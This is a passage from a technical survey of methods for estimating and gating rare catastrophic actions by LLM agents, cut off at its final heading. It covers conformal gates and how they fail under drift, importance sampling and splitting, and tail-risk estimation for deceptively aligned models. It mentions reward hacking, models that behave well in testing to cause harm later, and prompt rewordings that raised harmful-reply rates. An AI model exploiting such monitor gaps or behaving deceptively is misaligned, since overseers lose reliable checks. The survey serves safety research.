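A gate that checks each action separately gives a weaker guarantee for the whole trajectory. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that if each of K steps fails with probability at most α, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as Kα. The usual remedy is to divide the target for the whole trajectory by K and apply the result to each step. For a 50-step agent with a target of 10⁻⁴ per trajectory, the target per step is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which requires at least 499,999 calibration trajectories.

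Controlling the average rate of harm per step is worse still. In one comparison, Yu and colleagues calibrated a gate to keep the share of executed steps that were harmful within a target. The gate met the target, but in three of the four settings they display, it did not change the proportion of harmful trajectories, which stayed between 13% and 23%.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, avoid both problems by treating the whole trajectory as the unit. Each step j gets a score S_j between 0 and 1, and the trajectory's score is

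1 − (1 − S_1)(1 − S_2)…(1 − S_T).

A trajectory's score is high if it contains one alarming step or many mildly suspicious ones. For example, ten steps that each score 0.05 give 0.40. The paper's main theorem applies the conformal guarantee to these trajectory scores. The steps within a trajectory may depend on one another in any way, as long as complete trajectories are exchangeable.

A score for the complete trajectory comes too late to prevent harm during the run, such as deleting a database. ToolChain-CRC therefore adds an alarm that can stop a run early. Yu and colleagues define a loss that depends on when the run stops. Their gate scores each action before it happens and stops the run at the first score above a threshold. The loss is 1 if harm occurred before that point. A higher threshold can only make the run longer, so the loss is monotone in the threshold. The developer can calibrate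 this gate by replaying logs of ungated runs, provided that the gate doesn't influence the agent before stopping a run.

ToolChain-CRC's experiments used a target of 8%. In the most realistic experiment, a scripted agent retrieved passages from a public question-answering dataset and called a counting tool, and the tasks became harder halfway through. After the change, a gate that scored only final answers let through failures on 35.5% of tasks. A fixed threshold on whole trajectories let through failures on 22.9%, although the same approach had met the target in the simulations. The full method, which also adjusts to drift, let through failures on 5.5%.

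It achieved this by stopping 86.4% of the tasks. About 40% of the 13.6% it accepted had failed. The result meets the target because ToolChain-CRC, like standard conformal risk control, counts accepted failures as a share of all tasks. Most users would probably care more about the share of accepted tasks that failed.

The adjustment for drift gives more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble current ones. Let n_eff be the effective number of trajectories after weighting, and m the number of candidate thresholds. The developer picks a threshold whose weighted average loss is at most

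α − √(ln(m/δ)/(2n_eff)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss is then at most α plus a drift term. The drift term is the distance between the weighted calibration data and current trajectories, multiplied by a limit on how fast risk can change with that distance. Opoku and Banahene estimate both the distance and the limit from data, and describe the result as approximate.

This theorem isn't usable for rare events. The square root has to be smaller than α, which for α = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05 requires an n_eff of about 150 million, even with a single candidate threshold. Without drift, the exact binomial bound needs 30,000 trajectories for the same target. Even at their target of 8%, the estimated margin for drift and sampling error had a median of 67.5 percentage points after the tasks changed. They present this margin as a warning that the calibration data no longer fit, which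 seems the right way to use it.

### How much a gate has to block

Kotte (2026) asks in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* how much any gate must withhold. Here the target applies to the outputs that pass. Let μ be the average loss without a gate, and suppose a share p of outputs passes. The passing outputs contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

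share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For a large open model extracting names from text, with μ = 24% and α = 10%, the gate has to withhold at least 15.6% of outputs, however much calibration data there is. Only a gate that ranks outputs perfectly can reach this minimum.

This limit is hardly a constraint for catastrophic actions. With μ = 10⁻³ and α = 10⁻⁴, the gate has to stop only 0.09% of trajectories. The practical problem is false alarms. If a score flags nine in ten harmful trajectories but also 2% of harmless ones, the gate stops about 2% of all trajectories, more than 20 times the minimum.

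Kotte also calibrated the gate's threshold on one dataset and used it on another, with a target loss of 10%. The gate missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The new datasets were much harder, with an average loss of at least 40% before gating, so any gate that met the target had to withhold at least a third of outputs. Li found a more severe failure in classifiers of network attacks. When Li applied a classifier calibrated on one dataset to traffic from another, its prediction sets missed the true label every time in all 12 tests, even where its top guess was right 78% of the time.

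### When deployment differs from calibration

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of tasks. Each calibration trajectory gets a weight w_i, the probability of its task in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. For a new task with weight w, the rule becomes

(w + w_1L_1(λ) + … + w_nL_n(λ))/(w + w_1 + … + w_n) ≤ α.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) points out that weighted conformal methods require weights that are known or very accurately estimated. The chance of harm on a given task must also stay the same.

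The weights also change the lowest possible target. Suppose there are 20,000 calibration trajectories with an average weight of 1. For a task ten times as common in deployment as in calibration, the lowest target is 10/20,010, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A kind of task that never appeared in calibration has an infinite weight, so the only safe choice is to block it. But a developer who estimates the weights from the calibration tasks alone won't notice that such tasks are missing.

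An uncorrected shift matters far more when the target rate of harm is low. In the earlier example, the missing kind of task added 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the rate of harm, which is negligible against a target of 10% but five times a target of 10⁻⁴.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, drops every assumption about the data and adjusts the gate as results arrive. It replaces the fixed target with a working target α_t, and after each trajectory updates it:

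α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if a harmful trajectory passed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A failure makes the gate stricter, and each trajectory without one relaxes it slightly. Adding up the updates over T trajectories gives

α_(T+1) = α_1 + γ(αT − number of failures).

When α_t is negative, the gate blocks everything, so no further failure can occur, and α_t never falls below −γ. The number of failures is therefore at most αT + α_1/γ + 1, so the long-run failure rate can't exceed α.

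This guarantee is weak when the error is a catastrophe. If α = α_1 = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, an early database deletion lowers α_t to about −0.005, and the gate blocks roughly the next 9,800 trajectories before it reopens. Over a million trajectories, the guarantee allows up to 101 deletions. The method becomes stricter only after somebody detects a failure, and the gate keeps relaxing while a judge misses failures. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods under smoothness assumptions, but its updates also depend on observed errors.

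The adaptive method missed the target in 14 of Kotte's 16 transfers at each of seven step sizes. This may not be a fair test, because as the paper describes the method, an output passes when its reliability score is above the threshold, but the update lowers the threshold after failures, which would let more outputs through. Kotte also gives a theoretical argument, independent of the experiment, that if a gate learns the outcomes only of outputs that pass, and the data can shift arbitrarily, any gate that sometimes lets outputs through can be made to exceed its target. To avoid this, the gate also needs outcomes for the outputs it withholds.

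Anytime-valid selective rules use this extra feedback. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) start with the gate closed and use the betting method to test each candidate threshold as results come in. The gate opens to the most permissive threshold with enough evidence of safety. Under assumptions that include a limit on how fast the safe threshold can change, with high probability the failure rate among released outputs stays below α plus a shrinking margin at every moment. They argue that long-run averages are the wrong goal for an organisation with a strict error budget, since a good average later can't undo an earlier incident.

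The observed failure rate among released outputs never exceeded its target in 480 test streams, or in 16 further tests with deliberately unfavourable orderings. In nine of those 16, however, the gate stayed closed throughout, so no outputs were released. The underlying failure rates in the main tests ranged from 5% to 34%. In all the tests, an automatic checker judged every output, including those withheld.

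Of these methods, this one is best suited to an event that must not happen even once, because it requires evidence before it lets the agent act. But the published version would take far too long to let the agent act. With 15 thresholds, δ = 0.05 and α = 10⁻⁴, its betting rule needs about 640 million clean trajectories to approve a threshold, while all-or-nothing bets would need about 64,000. The developer must also know whether each blocked action would have been harmful. This is feasible if harm is defined by the command itself, but much harder if it is defined by the damage the command would have done.

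### Where conformal gates work well

The 1/(n + 1) limit isn't unique to conformal methods, since simple counting has a similar one. Conformal methods also work with any model and any score, give exact guarantees from limited data, and reduce harm as well as measure it. They are also accurate for common errors. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for the share of polyp tissue missed in medical images, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. When Gibbs and Candès applied the adaptive method to stock-market volatility, its error rate stayed near 10% even through the 2008 financial crisis.

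Agents also make frequent, milder mistakes. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a phone, where typical harms include granting an unwanted permission or sending a message to the wrong person. The gate scores every proposed tap or swipe, and a second model decides whether to cancel a risky action, reconsider it or ask the user. The paper gives 1% as an example of a target a user might choose. On 150 harmful tasks, CORA handled 80% correctly, compared with 44% for the AutoGLM phone agent without a gate. On harmless tasks, its rate of needless interruptions was 0.4%. However, CORA did not reduce harmful actions. Its harm rate was 4.4%, slightly higher than AutoGLM's 3.6%.

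Failures at these rates provide plenty of calibration data. If an agent emails the wrong person in 2% of tasks, 10,000 calibration trajectories contain about 200 mistakes. With a target of 0.5%, the gate may let 49 of them through, and the developer can use the same data to count how many harmless emails it would hold up.

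## Rare outputs on a given task: reweighting and splitting

Simple counting and conformal gates both need at least a million trajectories to handle a rate of one in a million. Two techniques from physics and engineering can get more information from each trajectory. Importance sampling draws trajectories from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Splitting keeps the original model but makes extra copies of partial trajectories that seem headed for failure.

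Reweighting and splitting both apply when the task is fixed and the outcome varies because the model's output is sampled at random. An agent asked to free up disk space might delete the production database in one run in a million, even though every run starts from the same instructions and files. This one-in-a-million chance is the task's elicitation probability, the probability that a single run on a fixed input produces the harmful event.

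### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The target model is the one whose rate of the harmful event the developer wants to know. Let P(x) be the probability that this model produces trajectory x, and let h(x) be 1 if x contains the harmful event and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability p is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible trajectories.

Now suppose the developer samples from an altered model instead, called the proposal model, which produces x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

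p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. The sum is the average of w(x)h(x) over trajectories from the proposal model, so the developer can draw n of them and estimate p as

(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + … + w_nh_n)/n.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is p, as long as the proposal model has some chance of producing every harmful trajectory that the target model can produce. Language models normally meet this condition because they give every token some probability, but a proposal model may fail to meet it if sampling is restricted to the most likely tokens, as is common.

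For example, suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the proposal model makes every harmful trajectory 200,000 times as likely, so that 20% of its trajectories are harmful. Each harmful trajectory then has a weight of 1/200,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. A sample of 1,000 trajectories contains about 200 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 200 × 5 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. The estimate varies only with the number of harmful trajectories in the sample, so its relative standard error is √(0.8/(0.2 × 1,000)), or about 6%. Direct sampling would need 250 million trajectories for the same precision.

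The weights are rarely this even. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. Let r be the share of the proposal model's trajectories that are harmful. Let D be the variance of the weights among those harmful trajectories, divided by the square of their mean. The squared relative standard error is then

(1 − r + D)/(rn).

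With D = 4 in the example, the error rises from 6% to 15%. The ideal proposal model would have r = 1 and D = 0. It would produce only harmful trajectories, in the same proportions as the target model, with probability P(x)h(x)/p. Every weight would equal p, so a single sample would give p exactly. Nobody can build this model without already knowing p, but a good proposal model should resemble it by failing often and making all failures more likely by about the same factor.

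### Why the environment cancels out

An agent's trajectory also depends on its environment, such as the output of a command or the reply of a simulated user. The developer usually can't calculate how likely those responses were, but doesn't need to. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's probability for each of its own outputs and the environment's probability for each response. If both models run in the same simulator, the environment's factors are identical in P(x) and Q(x), so they cancel:

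w = [P(a_1)/Q(a_1)] × [P(a_2)/Q(a_2)] × … × [P(a_T)/Q(a_T)],

where a_t is the model's output at turn t and each probability is conditional on everything before it. Angell and colleagues give this formula for conversations with a simulated user, although they tested only single replies.

The cancellation fails if altering the model also alters the environment. For instance, if the altered model also plays the simulated user, the weight has to include the user's messages. The weight must also cover everything the agent writes, including its reasoning.

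The developer therefore needs the target model's probability for every token that the proposal model produced, under the same system prompt and sampling settings as in deployment. Small errors accumulate. If the log-probability of each token is off by 0.001 in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about seven over 2,000 tokens. These requirements mostly limit the method to open models and to developers testing their own models.

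### How long trajectories ruin the weights

Suppose the harmful trajectories are 2,000 tokens long, and the logarithm of P/Q varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. P and Q then differ by only about 10% in the probability of a typical token. But the variances add across tokens, so the logarithm of the full weight has a variance of 2,000 × 0.01 = 20, and one standard deviation changes the weight by a factor of about 87.

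If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, 1 + D equals e^20, or about 485 million. The usable share of the harmful samples is the reciprocal, about two in a billion. With the same 20% failure rate, reaching a 6% error would take about 600 billion samples, over 2,000 times as many as direct sampling. A run of 1,000 samples would typically give an estimate more than ten times too low, because it would miss the rare trajectories whose enormous weights make up most of the true total.

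| Length in tokens | Usable share if the standard deviation is 0.1 per token | Standard deviation per token that leaves 10% usable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.068 |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion | 0.034 |
| 20,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.011 |

This problem, known as weight degeneracy, affects every field that reweights sequences. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys it in fields from molecular simulation to climate science. When the ratios at each step are independent, the mean squared weight grows exponentially with sequence length. Here it grows by 1% per token, so over 2,000 tokens it grows by a factor of more than 400 million.

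The remedy is to alter the model only at the tokens that matter. Doubling the probability of the right token at 18 positions makes a trajectory about 262,000 times as likely, which is more than the example needed. If the two models assign the same probabilities to the other 1,982 tokens, those tokens add nothing to the variance. A comment on the LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* suggests enforcing this with a cap on the total amplification. The sampler tracks the product of the amplification factors used so far and returns to the target model once the product reaches the cap, so no event can become more likely by more than that factor.

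### Steering the model, then switching back

Angell and colleagues build their proposal models with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it writes to make a chosen kind of behaviour more common. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but also moves the model further from the target, which makes the weights more uneven. They use two techniques to limit this.

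One option is to have the steered model write the first few tokens of a reply, then switch back to the target model for the rest. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the sampling procedure as under the target model, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. This suits harmful requests, where the first words often determine whether the model will refuse.

The other is to mix the models. At each token, the sampler uses a weighted average of the steered model's probabilities and the target model's. If the target model has a share α in this average, no token's ratio P/Q can exceed 1/α. This prevents infinite weights but is a weak limit for long outputs, since with α = 0.5 the weight of a 100-token reply could still reach 2^100. Mixing whole trajectories gives a much stronger limit. The tester chooses one of the two models at random before each run, picking the target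 model with probability α, and uses the weight

P(x)/(αP(x) + (1 − α)Q(x)),

which can never exceed 1/α at any length.

The developer still has to choose how strongly to steer, how much to mix and when to switch. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which looks for the settings closest to the ideal proposal model. They first collect replies using randomly chosen settings. For each candidate setting φ, they then compute

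−(1/k) Σ w(x_i)h(x_i) log Q_φ(x_i)

over the k replies and choose the setting with the lowest value. This favours settings under which the target model's own harmful replies are likely. One set of replies can score every candidate, so they don't need to sample from each one.

In the main test, they used a tenth of the 313 harmful requests to choose settings, then drew 1,000 replies per request from the resulting proposal model. They compared the estimates with those from 10,000 direct samples per request for each of five models. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

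The test can't confirm much below 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 direct samples contain no failures 37% of the time at that rate, and the comparison left out requests with no direct failures. The paper reports far smaller estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, but doesn't check them against direct samples.

An innocuous rewording of that request raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, so a precise estimate for one input may be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues generated 25 rewordings of each request and used importance sampling to find the most dangerous one. Direct sampling supported their ranking of the wordings. When they drew 100 replies for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate.

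### Training the proposal model

Steering may be impractical for very rare failures. Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to construct the steering and harmful replies to tune it, and neither may be available for a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal model by changing the target model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Training needs a substitute signal that gives useful feedback before any failure has occurred. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and the training procedure strengthens it when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are even enough. After training, the developer draws fresh samples and uses the exact weights, so the substitute signal affects the precision of the estimate but doesn't bias it.

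They tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token within the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but they allow the method to be checked accurately at rates too low to measure by ordinary counting. At every step of an ordinary run, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even from runs in which the token never appears. These estimates served as reference values, and for the rarest events, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, their standard errors were about 1%.

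Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by the quantile log error, the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate/true probability)|

over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. They avoid the more usual mean squared relative error because it treats underestimates too lightly. An estimate ten times too high contributes 81 to that measure, while an underestimate can never contribute more than 1, even if it is zero. Under the quantile log error, being ten times too low is as bad as being ten times too high, and an estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong. This is clearly a better measure for catastrophic risks.

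The table gives GPT-2 results for an error of at most a factor of ten. The direct sampling figures are close to 3/p, as the rule of three implies.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Proposal samples | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949-fold |
| Three words in order within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
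| Three words in any order within 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common words in order within 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none: about 60 times the cost |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving was over 800-fold at all three lengths, even after counting the 38,400 trajectories used to train each proposal model. For common events, training the proposal model takes far more effort than direct sampling. The savings also shrink when an event requires several words, because the proposal model has to cover more ways of producing it. On Gemma-2, the method needed about four times as many samples as on GPT-2 for comparable ten-token events.

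These results are impressive, but the events had an unusually good training signal, the probability of the token that defines the event. A database deletion has no such signal. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary condition instead, such as issuing any delete command. This would produce some harmless deletions, which waste samples but do little damage to the estimate. A signal that is too narrow is worse, because the proposal model may stop producing some of the ways the failure can happen.

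Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare texts without building a proposal model. They start from a complete text, cut it at a random point and let the original model rewrite the rest. They then accept or reject the new version using a rule that favours more extreme scores. Repeating this with several strengths of preference gives samples that they can reweight together. They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for passages that were unusually hard to read. Dorman (2026) reports in slides a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. But when Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it was accurate for moderately rare events and found no cases of those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. It seems hard to reach isolated kinds of text through small rewrites.

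### Splitting: copying promising runs

Splitting runs the unmodified model and pauses a batch of trajectories at fixed checkpoints, where it copies those that look closest to the harmful event and drops some of the others. Each trajectory has a weight, which is divided equally among its copies. If a trajectory with weight 0.001 becomes 25 copies, each has weight 0.00004. The estimate is the total weight of the trajectories that end in harm.

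Suppose an agent can delete a production database only after finding the password and then logging in to the server. The developer starts 1,000 trajectories, each with a weight of 0.001.

- **First checkpoint.** Twenty agents have found the password, with a total weight of 0.02. The developer copies each one 25 times, giving 500 trajectories with weight 0.00004. The other 980 are reduced to 500, which share the remaining weight of 0.98.
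- **Second checkpoint.** Of the 500 agents with the password, 25 have logged in. Their total weight is 0.001. Copying each one 20 times gives 500 trajectories with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. All the others are again reduced to 500, with a total weight of 0.999.
- **End of the run.** Five of the 500 logged-in agents delete the database, and no other agent does. The estimate is 5 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the three observed shares (2% × 5% × 1%) gives the same result, 1 in 100,000. Each of the three steps is common enough to count, even though the full sequence is rare. If all the agents at a given stage are equally likely to reach the next, the estimate's relative standard error is about 53%. Direct sampling would need about 350,000 trajectories to be as precise, and a direct sample of 1,000 would have a 99% chance of containing no such event.

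The estimate is unbiased however the developer groups the trajectories, as long as the random selection within each group follows the weights. But its precision depends on the grouping. The five final deletions may all descend from a single agent that found the password in an unusual way, so they can't be treated as five independent observations. The safest way to measure the error is to repeat the whole procedure several times from the beginning.

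Splitting also needs no token probabilities and has no weights that degenerate as the agent's run gets longer. However, the developer must be able to save and copy the entire environment at each checkpoint, including files, running programs and the state of any simulated user. This is feasible in a virtual machine but not when the agent is using live outside services.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, brought a form of splitting from molecular simulation to language models. At each checkpoint their method sorts partial texts into groups and gives every group about the same number of places, however little weight it has. They first tested it on a small story-writing model, where the event was a toxic story with a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The results depended heavily on how they grouped the texts:

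| Grouping | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 times |
| By toxicity score of the partial text | 0.38 times |
| By the model's internal activations at first, then by toxicity score | 1.0 to 2.2 times |

Toxicity scores were a poor guide early in a story, because stories that turn toxic usually start with nothing toxic. Even the best grouping in the table only about doubled the efficiency of direct sampling. With 14,336 samples per run, the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability being estimated. However, about 97% of the method's runs found at least one toxic story, compared with about 16% expected from direct sampling.

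Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. In the three categories they show in detail, their average estimates from splitting were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, compared with 31% to 129% for their implementation of the steering method. This is weak evidence about how well steering can work, because their steering apparently did not make harm more common in the disinformation category, where 2.3% of the steered samples were harmful and the reference rate for the unaltered model was 2.6%. Splitting had no clear advantage over direct sampling in that category, since its estimates were spread about as widely as those from 1,024 direct samples would be. It did better in the rarest category, where the rate was 0.25%, but with only five runs.

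A more convincing advantage of splitting is that its samples remain useful when the definition of the event widens. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold and then lowered it, which raised the true probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the original splitting samples were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates were about 60% too low with steering and with the method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to predict from a partial text how it will end. A proposal model designed for one kind of failure may hardly ever produce the kinds that the developer adds later.

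For agents, the main difficulty is finding a score that measures progress towards a catastrophe. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty partway through a long research task predicts failure. The signal was of limited use, because an agent can recover from a doubtful start by changing its approach, or fail after a confident one. Earlier mistakes look like a better signal. In software tasks studied in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. But ordinary mistakes aren't necessarily steps towards a catastrophe, so concrete milestones, such as obtaining a password or write access, are probably a better choice when the harmful event requires them.

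### The failure that never appears in the sample

Importance sampling and splitting share a more serious weakness. Suppose an agent can delete the database in two ways. With probability 10⁻⁶ it follows a misleading instruction in a file, and with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶ it writes a faulty clean-up script. The proposal model follows the misleading instruction in 20% of its runs, and those runs all have equal weights, but it writes the faulty script no more often than the target model does.

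A sample of 1,000 contains about 200 deletions, all caused by the misleading instruction. The estimate is 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 6%, but the true probability is ten times higher. In 99.1% of repetitions, the sample contains no faulty script, so a developer who runs the method once will almost certainly get an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. In the other 0.9%, a single faulty script with a weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 10⁻³, which is 100 times too high. The method is still unbiased, because these rare large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

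No diagnostic calculated from the sample would reveal this. The usual one is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is small when a few trajectories have most of the total weight. It would expose the collapse in the 2,000-token example, but here it is at its maximum among the harmful trajectories because their weights are all equal. Another check is whether the weights of all trajectories, harmful or not, average 1, as they should. Missing a failure with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶ changes that average by only 9 × 10⁻⁶. Yang and colleagues also warn that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the proposal model covers failures nobody has observed.

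Splitting can miss the same failure. If the developer copies agents that have found the password, but the clean-up script runs with its own permissions, the procedure will thin out the dangerous trajectories that use the script. The five deletions in the earlier run would still give an estimate of 10⁻⁵, and the result would not show that the script was another route to deletion.

Mixing in trajectories from the target model limits the possible error, but not by much. If half of the 1,000 trajectories come from the target model and none of those contains a new kind of failure, the rule of three bounds the probability of such failures at 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 6,000 times the estimate of 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling can't give a better upper bound than counting without an assumption about what the proposal model covers.

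The assumption concerns failure-form coverage, the share of the target model's failures that are of a kind also found among the proposal model's samples. In the example, coverage is only 10%. A developer could measure it on a related failure that is common enough to find by direct sampling. If direct sampling finds 30 such failures, all of kinds that the proposal model also produces, the 95% lower limit on coverage is 90%, so including the missing kinds would raise the estimate by at most about 11%. This correction assumes that the rare failure has the same coverage as the common one.

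Building several proposal models in different ways also helps the developer spot gaps, because one model may find a kind of deletion that another missed. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence that they have no gaps, since they may all have been built from the same examples of failure.

### How close the tests have come to agents

None of these experiments estimated the rate of a catastrophic action by an agent using tools. Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The splitting tests used short stories and replies to harmful requests. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, while an agent working for an hour can easily write tens of thousands.

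EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a reasoning model will exploit a flaw in the way its task is scored. The researchers start the model's reasoning with generated text that makes such exploits more likely, then reweight the resulting samples. They assume that when exploits are very rare, a model will most likely reason about one before attempting it. That assumption may become less reliable as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

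A similar approach could work for longer tasks if the developer alters the model only at a critical moment. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens but the decision to delete a database depends on 50 of them. If the target model writes everything else, only those 50 tokens affect the weight, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, 61% of the harmful samples would be usable. The developer would have to know where the critical moment occurs, and would miss failures that begin somewhere else. Splitting doesn't require choosing a critical moment, but it needs milestones that every route to the failure passes through.

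*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* avoids reweighting by measuring failures in several amplified models and extrapolating to the original model.

A developer can first check the chosen method on agent failures that occur at moderate rates. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴, 100,000 direct runs would produce about ten cases, which is expensive but possible for short tasks. These cases would show whether the method's estimate is roughly right and whether the altered or copied runs produce the same kinds of failures as the direct runs. At 10⁻⁶ the same check would take 100 times as many runs, so confidence in estimates at that level will mostly depend on how well the method did on more common failures.

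## Rare inputs: estimating how much of the input space triggers failure

A harmful event can also be rare because few inputs trigger it. An agent might delete the production database every time a task contains one unusual combination of file names, and never otherwise. The elicitation probability is then 1 on a few tasks and 0 on the rest, so sampling more outputs on an ordinary task will not reveal the failure. The failure rate is the share of deployment tasks that contain a trigger.

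Random testing will usually miss a rare trigger that a deliberate search might find. But even at 30 tokens, with a vocabulary of about 48,000, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ possible prompts. A red team that finds one trigger among them still doesn't know whether all the triggers together make up a millionth of real inputs or a trillionth.

Write D for the distribution of inputs, M(x) for the model's output on input x, and C for a check that returns 1 if an output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is

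p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is drawn from D.

Estimating p when it is too small to observe is called low-probability estimation.

### Estimating the chance of a trigger nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that estimating how much of the input space triggers failure could expose a dangerous model even if nobody finds a trigger. The center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, is particularly concerned about deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training and testing so that they can cause harm later.

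A deceptively aligned model has to tell tests from real opportunities, and it will probably make an occasional mistake. Suppose it mistakenly takes a catastrophic action on a trillionth of the inputs a red team's procedure could generate. The red team will almost certainly never see this happen. But a harmless model would be far less likely to take a catastrophic action on inputs from the same procedure, because such actions are too complex to happen by accident. If the two probabilities were 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴⁰, we could tell the models apart even if our estimates were wrong by a factor of a million.

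The center gives an example of how to get such a number without observing a failure. Suppose the check flags an action only if 20 internal features of the model are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. A tester can easily measure each frequency. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the features activate independently. If some rare circumstance activated all 20 together on one input in a billion, ordinary testing would probably miss it, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10³¹. The method therefore has to find any structure in the model that links the features.

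### The catastrophe detector

The check C has to recognise catastrophic actions without seeing their consequences. The center calls it a catastrophe detector and assumes that it has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe and that a useful model can almost always avoid triggering it. The center doesn't yet know how to build one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each proposed action. The trusted model would have more time to think, and could question the stronger model and run experiments.

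Low sensitivity matters less here than it does when estimating a rate. A detector that recognised only one catastrophe in a million would reduce the deceptive model's estimate from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁸, which is still far above 10⁻⁴⁰. The argument fails if the weaker model has no chance of recognising some kind of catastrophe and the stronger model knows this. It also fails if false alarms are too common. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless action in a billion, the estimate for both models would be about 10⁻⁹.

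Critics of the proposal compared it with earlier attempts to prove that small changes to an input can't change a network's output. Those methods also pass a description of the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) from layer to layer. The critics' impression was that these methods give very weak results because they lose track of how activations are related. Proponents replied that they want a best guess rather than a guaranteed bound, so their estimate need not become less precise at every layer. They conceded that this makes it harder to know whether an estimate is reasonable, especially after someone trains a model to lower that estimate.

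Another objection was that tracking the relationships between every pair of layers could take more computation than training the model did. The proponents hope to track only the relationships that training selected for and treat the others as random. They agreed that the whole plan was not especially likely to work as hoped.

There are also theoretical limits, because accurately estimating how often an arbitrary program returns 1 is at least as hard as problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The center responds that an estimate needs only as much information about the model as the training process used, which should be enough to detect deliberate misbehaviour. This is a research goal, and no experiment has yet shown it for a trained language model.

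### A test with known answers

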